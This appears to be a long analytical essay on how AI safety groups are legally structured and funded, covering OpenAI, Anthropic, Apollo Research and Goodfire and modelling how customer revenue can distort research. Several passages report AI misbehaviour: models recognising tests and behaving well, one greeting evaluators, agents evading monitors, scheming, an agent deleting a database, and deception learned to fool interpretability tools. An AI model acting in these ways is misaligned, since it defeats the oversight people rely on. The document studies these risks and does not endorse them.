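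A Delaware company can drop its public benefit corporation (PBC) status fairly easily. The Delaware General Assembly originally required the holders of 90% of each class of stock to agree before an existing corporation could become a PBC. Current law sets no special vote for entering or leaving the status, so a company can do either through an ordinary charter amendment. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court a year later, before news of the change came out.

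Delaware bars a nonprofit corporation without shares from merging with a public benefit corporation, so a charity that wants to become one has to transfer its staff and property some other way. That transfer gives an attorney general a chance to ask whether the charity got a fair price.

### The other forms, and what all of them miss

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's offer to buy Twitter. The offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duty even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public interest and perhaps refused,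 though nothing would have forced them to.

| Form | Main duty | Who can enforce it | What it has to publish | Usual consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (US charity) | Serve its charitable purpose and avoid private benefit | State attorney general, tax authority, often fellow directors | Annual tax return | Repayment, tax penalties, removal of directors, loss of tax exemption |
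| Project under a fiscal sponsor (comprehensive version) | The sponsor's duties | The sponsor, and those who can act against it | Nothing of its own | The sponsor withholds money or removes the leaders |
| Ordinary company (Delaware) | Loyalty and care toward the company and its shareholders | Shareholders | Financial accounts if listed | Damages, mostly for disloyalty |
| PBC (Delaware) | Balance profit, the people affected and the named benefit | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of stock if listed | Financial accounts if listed; the benefit statement goes only to shareholders by default | A court order; damages are unlikely without a conflict of interest |
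| University laboratory | The university's duties and the terms of its grants | The university, funders, the state | Varies; public universities answer records requests | Repayment of grants, discipline for misconduct |
| Government institute (UK) | Follow ministers' lawful instructions | Ministers, Parliament, and courts if it acts unlawfully | Its department's accounts, answers to information requests | Ministers change its leaders or budget |
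| Team inside an AI company | Follow the employer's instructions | Management | Nothing of its own | Reassignment or dismissal |

Ellman observed that a nonprofit's strict duties concern money, not the quality of its work, and none of the other forms fills that gap. Suppose an alignment group publishes a test for deception, and other researchers later discover that the models had recognized the test in every run and behaved well as a result. If the group is a charity, it spent its money on its stated purpose, and an attorney general has nothing to recover. If it is a PBC, its directors approved the project after a proper briefing. The board might even present the paper as a success in its biennial statement, because it could have chosen the number of publications as its standard.

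Rules on research misconduct come closest to penalizing flawed tests. Universities that take US federal research money have to investigate fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but the federal definition of misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion, so it doesn't cover a flawed test done in good faith. Contract law also helps little. A developer that paid for a careless test could sue the evaluator, whatever the evaluator's organizational form, but it has little reason to complain about a report that was too favorable.

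There are good reasons for the law not to regulate the quality of research. Judges are in no position to decide whether an experiment had the right control group, and a law that punished wrong results would make researchers avoid risky questions. But as a result, an organization's leaders can meet every legal duty while its research gets worse. Anyone who wants an organizational form to protect research quality has to add controls that the law does not require.

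### OpenAI: a charity on top of a company

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added such controls. Theirs are the best-documented attempts to hold a company to its mission under heavy financial pressure, though neither is an AI safety research organization. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, uses "aligned structuring" for designs that divide control and income so that the public interest comes before profit.

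OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to the Future of Life Institute, its founders believed that a charity, free from the profit motive, could best develop AI. Later they needed more capital than donors would give, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. This "capped-profit" company limited how much investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI was not transparent about how high the cap was.

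The nonprofit's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors behind the dismissal left.

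An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a board could stop a dangerous project. But it shows that legal authority over a chief executive may have little effect if other people can make it too damaging to use. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, credits the reversal to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace, neither of which had a vote on the board.

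In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the capped-profit company into a Delaware PBC and releasing it from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange and used them to fund separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract investment. Opponents wrote an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", that called the plan illegal and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025, the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control.

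OpenAI completed a revised version in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on conditions set out in a memorandum of understanding. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation now has these powers:

- It can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to the company's safety procedures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
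- It owns 26% of the company. The Future of Life Institute reports that this stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and that the foundation gets more if the company's value reaches a set milestone.

The committee has an unusually strong power to halt a release, but its members have to decide to use it. Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation also has a lot of money at stake, since each 1% fall in the company's value would cost it $1.3 billion at the October 2025 valuation.

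Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have reduced the nonprofit to making grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill worries that potential profits could sway them. OpenAI has taken some steps to limit that influence. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

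Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, went to court instead, suing OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over the company's shift away from its origins. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general obtained conditions on control and safety without having to win a trial, because OpenAI wanted to avoid their objections to its restructuring. They had this leverage because OpenAI started as a charity. If its founders had chosen an ordinary company in 2015, no attorney general would have had charitable assets to protect.

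### Anthropic: a trust that picks the directors

Anthropic has been a company from the start, so it had to create its own outside check. It is a PBC whose stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees and holds a special class of stock that lets it choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement is meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

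By the time Anthropic offered shares to the public in November 2026, the board had seven seats, and the trust had the power to fill four of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for investors, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
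| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

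Class F is a single share, and a majority of the co-founders decides how to vote it. Any four of them can therefore control 50.1% of the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

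Ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders or change the trust's majority on the board. The trust's power over the founders is harder to judge. Its majority can outvote the other directors on anything the board decides, but Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to require anyone to refer the release of a dangerous model to the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

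The trust has also been slow to use its power. One of its four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on October 7. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive breaking ties. So for over four months the trust had the power to appoint a majority of the board, but its appointees did not form one. Neither the agreement that governs the trust nor a separate voting agreement was public at that point, so outsiders could not check whether anything limited the trust's choices.

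Under Delaware's rules, the trust probably can't sue over the balancing duty either. Its one share has no economic rights and falls far short of both 2% of the company and $2 million in stock. If the directors neglect the mission, the trust's remedy is to replace them.

In October 2026 the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Like donors on a charity's board, these trustees could easily miss a flawed experiment unless they hired people who could spot it.

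### Did the structures hold?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares the structures and behavior of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but Google is an ordinary company, OpenAI has moved through several forms, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favor of money, largely because training and running AI systems takes so much capital. In the summary, *Coming Soon*, Lévesque adds that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

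Including Google is useful because it has no unusual structure, so if such structures restrained companies, the other two should have behaved differently from it. But three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same customers, staff and investors. The comparison can show that structure alone is not enough, but it can't rule out that structure has some effect, since nobody knows what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary company, and a product that a board quietly rejected may never become public. The part about listings is also a forecast, because the report came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

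The companies have a reasonable case for their designs. Anthropic presents its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their votes protect it from investors who might want faster releases. According to the Reuters story, Anthropic also has a plan for when the founders' special share is gone. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies have long used to slow down hostile takeovers. OpenAI argues that the mission and commercial success can advance together, with a nonprofit that controls the company and has a large stake to spend on charitable work.

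Both arguments depend on who ends up with the power. Protection from shareholders helps the mission only if the founders stay committed to it, and the founders also own ordinary stock, about 240 million shares each according to Lichtenberg. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which reduces the temptation to put the share price ahead of the mission, but each would still have a fortune that depends on that price.

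Some also disagree with Lévesque about whether structure matters. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that differences in governance may shape how OpenAI and Anthropic respond to controversial military contracts. This is possible, but the two companies' leaders may just have had different views, and one dispute isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

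Lévesque finds some advantages in a stock market listing, including more disclosure under securities law and more room for shareholder activism. At Anthropic, activists cannot win a general vote against a united group of founders. They may do better in court, since holding $2 million of stock now gives them the right to sue over the balancing duty. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices also risks ordinary securities claims.

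Fan and Nguyen make a proposal that is more relevant to research quality. They want corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. OpenAI's foundation has such a committee, and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, the two members of Anthropic's committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. A legal requirement would guarantee a committee, but a company could still fill it with people who cannot understand the experiments.

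### What carries over to an organization of thirty people

Small research groups mostly do not face the financial pressure that Anthropic does. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a group's thirty researchers cost $250,000 each per year, it needs $7.5 million a year, which a few donors could cover without asking for shares. A small group that takes outside investors can come under similar pressure, but it can usually decline them.

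OpenAI's plan drew two attorneys general, an organized opposition and years of press coverage. A small alignment charity that wants to turn itself into a company is also unlikely to get that much attention. An attorney general has the same powers over it but much less reason to spend months negotiating over its plan. The charity's own directors may be the only people who look closely at whether it gets a fair price for its software, data and name, and they aren't independent if they are about to receive shares in the new company.

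OpenAI's board gave way in November 2023 when hundreds of employees threatened to leave. Such a threat constrains the board of a small organization even more. In a group of thirty, four or five people may be the only ones who understand the main experiments, and a board that dismisses the research director could lose them all within a week. This can protect a bad director whose staff are loyal, but it also gives the staff real influence if they think the research has gone wrong.

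Control over board seats also matters for evaluators, and it again depends on holding a majority. Apollo Research's independent mission director holds one of three seats, so the other two directors can outvote that person, whereas Anthropic's trust can fill a majority. An evaluator has no model to release, so its closest equivalent to a committee's power to halt a release would be the power to publish a finding that a client wants kept quiet. A small board could give that power to one director who has no part in sales.

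A small PBC can also bind itself more tightly than the law does, at little expense. The Delaware Code lets a charter require the company to issue its benefit statement more often, make it public, and use an outside standard. A charter can also say that failing to balance interests properly counts as disloyalty, which would make it harder for directors to avoid paying damages. The board chooses what the statement measures, so it could report how many of the group's tests outside researchers had rerun, how many gave the same result, and which findings clients had asked to soften. A nonprofit could write the same promise into its bylaws.

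Such promises last only as long as the people who can amend them want to keep them. A charter can require more than a simple majority to remove the clause, but this helps only if the founders and their allies don't hold that many votes.

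## Selling safety: what customers' money can and cannot reveal

Customers can punish bad work without going through courts or regulators. A business that pays for a monitoring tool will cancel if the tool keeps missing failures. Some founders therefore think sales hold researchers accountable better than grants do, at least for safety research that can become a product.

### The case for charging

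Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, made a detailed version of this argument in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), which accompanied Apollo's conversion to a PBC. Hobbhahn defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit. Hobbhahn's candidates include evaluation software, monitors for AI agents, automated attacks that look for weaknesses, and tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

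The first argument is that customers provide feedback. Since late 2024, researchers have found what Hobbhahn calls "baby versions" of failures, such as scheming, that had previously only been predicted in theory. Ordinary users sometimes run into them too, as when an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. Unlike an evaluator who gets three days with an unreleased model, a company that monitors its customers' agents can watch such failures happen, change its tool, and see whether the change helped.

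Hobbhahn compares AI safety to solar power. The obstacle to solar power was scientific at first, so universities and research institutes were the best places to work on it. Companies were better at the later problems of manufacturing and adoption. Hobbhahn thinks some parts of AI safety have reached the point where people can learn at least as much from the market as from traditional research.

Companies can also raise more money. Hobbhahn expected that an organization could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo when it was a nonprofit. Hobbhahn guessed that venture capital also moves faster than philanthropy on average. The market could be large, since IT security accounts for about 5–10% of the IT market, and AI safety might take a similar share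 of a much bigger market. *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* gives a similar estimate and adds that a company's growth is not "capped by donor generosity".

A method for catching dangerous behavior also has to be used before it can protect anyone. In *AI safety needs startups*, the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact contrasts people who write white papers, hoping governments or AI companies will act on them, with people who build safety into products that customers rely on.

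Hobbhahn argues that even if such products are profitable, the market for them would take years to appear by itself, and that most people who understand the problem work at nonprofits or frontier AI companies. An ordinary business with no interest in extreme risks would probably wait for failures and then fix them, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

This is a good case, especially on the test of whether a verdict changes funding. A grantmaker may take a year to notice that a project has stalled, and may renew the grant anyway, whereas a customer with a useless tool has a reason to act every time the bill arrives.

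Hobbhahn also describes where the argument fails. Theoretical research has no obvious buyers, so nonprofits such as MIRI and ARC, which do a lot of it, should probably stay nonprofits. Most governance work doesn't lend itself to products either. And a company that starts with work that helps safety can get "pulled sideways". For example, it might sell safety evaluations to AI companies, find that the same customers will pay more for tests of what their models can do or for environments to train them in, and move its staff to that work. Hobbhahn admits to worrying personally about motivated reasoning here, because people can nearly always argue that the more profitable choice will help safety in the long run.

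Others are less optimistic. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Kat Woods, who thinks that nonprofits distort their founders' incentives slightly and companies distort them massively, because customers want to improve their own lives and mostly don't care about the rest of the world. Even Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, which is sympathetic to the commercial approach, concedes that the most serious dangers need public investment and international cooperation.

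One reader of Hobbhahn's essay, who was considering a similar business, worried instead that selling a "safety monitor" might make AI development more profitable by making AI reliable enough to use commercially. Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors could make AI more useful, but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since AI companies already employ hundreds of people to do that full-time. This seems right for one small company, but it is a weaker defense of the whole industry Hobbhahn hopes for, because that industry would matter only if many businesses deployed agents they otherwise wouldn't trust.

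### The work a buyer cannot see

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding good work can make the work worse. It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

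In the simplest version of the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one:

- The worker spends t₁ hours on the hidden task and t₂ on the visible one. The personal cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. People are happy to work up to some number of hours, and need a reason to go beyond it.
- The employer sees a signal x, which rises with t₂ but also contains some noise. The wage is αx + β, where β is fixed pay and α is the bonus rate.
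- The hidden task is essential. If t₁ is zero, the job is worth nothing to the employer, however large t₂ is.

Without a bonus, the worker works until more hours would be a burden, doesn't mind how those hours are divided between the tasks, and so follows the employer's instructions. Any bonus rewards only hours on the visible task, and because both tasks are equally tiring, the worker abandons the hidden one. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best bonus is zero. This result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't depend on the common explanation for fixed salaries, that workers dislike risky pay.

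A company that sells a monitor for coding agents faces the same problem. Buyers can see how the monitor handles everyday failures. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, for instance, Apollo's monitor catches 93% of high-severity failures, raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agents. A customer could compare these figures with its own logs.

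Suppose that once in ten million sessions, an agent recognizes the monitor and finds a way around it. For a customer that runs 100,000 sessions a month, this would happen about once every eight years, and the customer would probably not notice. Across a thousand such customers it would happen 120 times a year, but no single customer has much reason to pay for research on it.

Suppose a company has ten researchers, and the public benefit is the number working on everyday failures multiplied by the number working on a rare one. On fixed salaries, they can split evenly, for a benefit of 5 × 5 = 25. If their pay depends on what buyers notice, all ten work on everyday failures, and the benefit is 10 × 0 = 0. Even if a bonus made them do the work of fifteen people, the benefit would still be 15 × 0 = 0.

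That result is unfair to Hobbhahn, who expects product work to help with rarer and more serious failures too. A better way to detect one kind of misbehavior may work on another, and controls that stop a human intruder may also stop a misaligned AI. So suppose that each person's work on the product also contributes some fraction of what a dedicated researcher would contribute to research on the rare failure.

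| Research gained per person on the product | Benefit if all ten work on the product | Benefit if they split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 27.5 |
| One third | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 |

Following the customers does very badly when little carries over, but is the better choice when more than a third does. In a related result, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the visible task becomes more attractive if doing it makes the hidden task easier. Hobbhahn calls the transfer argument "load-bearing" and thinks that too little transfer would turn the product into a distraction. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most promising case, but wrote in January 2026 that this had not yet been confirmed in practice.

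Investment can make up for some of the shortfall. With a by-product of 0.1, a company of 55 people who all work on the product would do as much research on the rare failure as the evenly split team of ten, and would have a much better product. But if none of the product work carries over to the rare failure, growing the company won't reduce the shortfall as long as everyone works on the product.

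The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is also better placed than the public is here, because the employer wants both tasks done and so has a reason to give up the bonus. A customer wants only the visible task, so somebody else has to pay for the hidden one. A grant for general support is the closest thing to the model's fixed wage, because the money doesn't depend on this month's results. But like a fixed wage, it buys only the effort that people are willing to give anyway, and people can't learn from it whether they are spending that effort badly.

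Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer with two workers put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job, with strong rewards, and the hardest to measure in the other, with weak ones. The employer can also forbid tasks that compete for the worker's attention, and has most reason to do so when the main task is hard to measure. A safety company could follow this advice by having a separate product team, paying its researchers a flat salary, and refusing to sell the capability tests that worry Hobbhahn. Someone must still decide how many people each team gets, and the product team can support its request with sales figures.

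### How Apollo Research became a company

Apollo had been considering this step from the start. In *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023), Hobbhahn wrote that the group expected to leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, after 6–12 months and might become a nonprofit or a PBC. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether Apollo could find a product that increased safety. Hobbhahn warned that trying to maximize profit from audits or interpretability tools would create "obvious perverse incentives", and thought donors or governments would ideally pay for everything.

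When Apollo Research launched, it was $1.4 million short of funding for its first year, and it later acknowledged that raising money had taken more time and effort than expected. It was also already doing commercial work, including a contract to develop deception tests for what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. Apollo therefore had income from customers well before it changed its legal form, which makes the effects of that income and the new legal form harder to separate.

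Apollo Research announced the change on January 20, 2026. It thought that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work and that safety research and tools were drastically behind where they needed to be. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

A new product team would turn Apollo's research into tools, starting with a monitor for coding agents. Apollo promised to keep expanding its research. Philanthropy would continue to fund part of the governance work and some of the research, so the company didn't intend to make every project pay for itself.

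Investors paid for the product work through a seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. The investment firm 50Y led the round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said they understood and supported its mission, and that investors had offered more than it needed, but did not announce how much it raised.

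Donors had paid for much of the intellectual property that the new company wanted, such as software and methods, so the company could not simply take it. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property, and the company then bought it from the nonprofit at that price. This protected donors better than a price chosen by the founders would have, although Apollo published neither the price nor the valuation. Research property is also difficult to value separately from the people who know how to use it.

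The nonprofit kept some money, but Apollo had not yet settled the details of its future. Apollo planned to spend the money on the nonprofit's original mission, for example by helping other people enter the field of evaluations. Apollo said that it had told its philanthropic funders all along that it might become a PBC.

Apollo reserved the third seat on its board for a mission director, and will reserve the sixth if the board grows that large. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of AI progress. The arrangement is weakest if the board stops growing at five seats, because the only mission director would then have a fifth of the votes instead of a third.

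### What happened to Apollo's research

Apollo's research changed after its conversion in January 2026, but not in the direction that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives reason to fear. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) provides a baseline, and its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes the priorities four months after the conversion.

| Area | December 2024 | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|
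| Tests of AI models | A main activity | Second priority, with seven assessments of new models from February to October 2026 |
| How scheming arises | Studied mainly through tests | First priority |
| Interpretability | A main activity | No new papers listed; the last dates from February 2025 |
| Monitoring | Not a separate area | A team with research and product groups |
| Governance | A small team | Work on loss of control, AI use inside AI companies and automated AI research, with plans for a Washington office |

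AI companies pay for tests of their models, but few customers would pay to learn how training might produce scheming in models that don't exist yet. Apollo still moved that research to the top of its list, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. In December 2026 it published another paper on how reinforcement learning shapes a model's traits. Interpretability disappeared from the list, but the new investors are an unlikely cause, since Apollo's last interpretability paper came out eleven months before the conversion.

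Apollo also continued to report results that make its own tests look less useful. In October 2026, Apollo Research found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models, but references to being tested also appeared much more often in its output, so Apollo put less confidence in the improvement. Argon's reasoning even included a greeting to evaluators who might be reading it. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage research, so Apollo was less sure of the limits of that ability. An evaluator that cared only about selling tests would have had reason to play down these results.

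The commercial side has grown quickly too. Apollo introduced its monitor, Watcher, in February 2026. Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that Watcher now handles trillions of agent tokens (small pieces of text) a month, at companies that include multinationals. This gives Apollo a lot of real behavior to learn from, as Hobbhahn had hoped. According to Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the monitor's default settings draw on research into tens of thousands of real sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure.

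Customers' influence is easiest to see in the choice of monitoring topics. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists studies from July 2026 on how well language models judge the severity of coding agents' mistakes and on how to write good instructions for a monitor. Both are useful to Watcher's customers and might also help people catch an agent that is deliberately evading oversight, one of the failures Apollo wants to detect. One way to check for drift would be to compare how much of this research deals with evasion and how much deals with leaked passwords and deleted files.

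Apollo also separates research from products less strictly than Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend. The researchers who study scheming are on a different team from Watcher, but the monitoring researchers share a team with the product staff, and Apollo wants each group's work to inform the other's. This is how the transfer in Hobbhahn's argument is supposed to happen, but it could also expose the researchers to customers' priorities. Apollo lists Hobbhahn himself under "Monitoring & Product", so he now has to watch for the motivated reasoning he warned about while working in the part of the company that earns money.

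Having a product gives Apollo a conflict of interest it did not have before. In 2026 it looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, two systems that check what coding agents do. Apollo's product, Watcher, does a similar job for people who use the same companies' agents. Apollo might therefore gain customers by making these systems look bad, but it might also lose a valuable partner. It has since decided to concentrate on embedded evaluations, in which its staff work inside an AI company, starting with six people at OpenAI for four months.

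So far the record favors Apollo, but it is short. The company has been a PBC for less than eleven months and still has recent investment to draw on, so it may not yet have had to choose between an important question and next year's revenue. Lists of papers also don't show how many people work on each subject. A harder test will come if Watcher sells poorly, or if it sells so well that moving any researcher to the product would clearly increase revenue.

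### Luthien: a change of form for speed

Luthien, a start-up founded by Jai Dhyani and Scott Wofford, changed from a nonprofit to a PBC soon after Apollo did, more because of timing than because of what it could learn from customers. It had joined Seldon Lab, an accelerator (a short program that helps start-ups grow) that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profit companies. Luthien was still waiting for the US tax authority to approve its charitable status, and it found that the market for coding agents was changing faster than grants came through.

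These are sensible reasons to form a company, but they are little evidence of whether a company would do better research. A nonprofit might not have needed to convert if it could have gotten a grant in two weeks or joined the accelerator as a nonprofit. Hobbhahn proposes that funders pay people to explore an idea for six months before they choose a legal form, after which the money would become either a donation or shares. Hobbhahn names Seldon Lab among the programs that come close to this, but Luthien had to choose a form at the start to take part.

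Luthien modeled parts of its plan on Apollo's but gave its mission weaker protection. Its charter provides for a director chosen by an outside "Mission Guardian Entity", but the founders have postponed the appointment and set no deadline. In the meantime, they have signed pledges to the mission and hold shares with seven times the usual votes. If everyone else's shares carry one vote each, the founders keep a majority until their stake falls to one eighth of the company. This arrangement protects the mission from investors but not from the founders, who are most exposed to the motivated reasoning that Hobbhahn describes.

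The new company bought no intellectual property, because the founders had assigned their work directly to it. Luthien contacted its donors and settled the use of existing grants case by case. Its announcement describes plans, so it cannot show how customers' money later affected the research.

Other founders can probably copy at least the legal form easily. In a reply to Hobbhahn's essay, a founder of the safety start-up Fulcrum Research said they had met no seed-stage investor who cared that the company was a PBC. The founder thought the same was true of Theorem Labs, another safety start-up.

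### Goodfire: from understanding models to designing them

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has been a PBC since it launched in 2024, so it has no nonprofit period for comparison. It has raised much more money than Apollo's donors ever provided. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors in April 2025. In early 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to a press release on VCAonline.

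Goodfire's stated purpose has changed as it has grown. In 2024, it said it was dedicated to "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". It now says its mission is to build "the next generation of safe and powerful AI" by understanding it. During 2025 it also announced partnerships in genomics and materials science, where interpretability might reveal what a scientific model has learned about genes or materials. This work may be valuable, but it is only distantly related to preventing dangerous behavior.

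The most important change is in the research. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes a plan to use interpretability while a model is learning. If developers train a model on math problems written in the style of a pirate, it gets better at math but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools can separate and label parts of each training update, and the company is developing methods that would keep the improvement in math and discard the pirate speech. Similar methods might one day keep a model from learning to deceive.

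Goodfire says that this gives interpretability a measurable target, since researchers can check whether training produced the behavior they wanted. That is a scientific advantage, and Goodfire has some grounds for complaining that most earlier benchmarks had no clear connection to results that matter. Paying customers can also see whether such a target has been met.

The less visible task is to keep interpretability as an independent check. If developers train a model until an interpretability tool stops finding deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the tool misses. A commenter on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* said that critics were less worried about research on such methods than about Goodfire selling them to frontier AI companies. Another participant doubted that Goodfire planned to sell them.

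Goodfire takes the technical problem seriously. In one experiment, it used a detector to reward a model for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up claims. The detector read a frozen copy of the model, which the training could not alter. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell and that the detector could still find them in the trained model. It also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another.

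That suggestion may work, but it creates a second product that is harder to sell. A customer who wants fewer hallucinations can see whether the training tools succeeded. The tools held back for testing would show their value mainly by catching a model that had evaded the first set, which might happen rarely or never. Goodfire would therefore have to keep improving them with little sales incentive.

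## Mission drift: what happened when other nonprofits turned commercial

Apollo Research and Goodfire have not sold products long enough to show how commercial income affects research over a decade. Microfinance lenders, hospitals and nursing homes have much longer records. Hundreds of them started as nonprofits and later became companies, and economists have compared what they did before and after. The main worry in these fields is mission drift, a lasting shift of an organization's work away from its stated purpose, usually towards whatever brings in money.

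### How drift happens

An organization can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to abandon it. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) studies organizations that pursue a social purpose by selling things. Such an organization has both a social and a financial goal, and it answers to several groups that may want different things.

The financial goal is usually much easier to measure than the social one. The board of a lender that serves poor people can see last month's profit to the dollar, but might need years to find out whether the borrowers are any less poor. Someone will ask about a fall in profit at the next meeting, but the board may have no figure showing that the loans have stopped helping. So it closes a rural branch that loses money, and a year later it raises the minimum loan. Each decision may be sensible, but after enough of them the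 lender is no longer serving the same customers.

How much a board can learn from sales depends on who is buying. Ebrahim and colleagues distinguish "integrated" organizations, whose customers are also the people they exist to help, from "differentiated" ones, which sell to one group in order to help another. A microfinance lender is integrated. Its borrowers can turn down a bad loan, so the main danger is that the lender replaces poor borrowers with richer ones. A museum whose gift shop pays for free school visits is differentiated, and the shop's customers can be happy while the school visits get worse. Hospitals are somewhere in between, because patients are the beneficiaries but insurers or governments usually pay, and patients can't judge much of the care.

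A third-party evaluator that sells tests to AI companies is also a differentiated hybrid, because its customers are not the people it is meant to benefit. Ebrahim and colleagues see limits to how well new legal forms can prevent mission drift, and they emphasize the board's job of setting priorities when social and commercial goals conflict.

### Microfinance: cheaper loans, but for whom?

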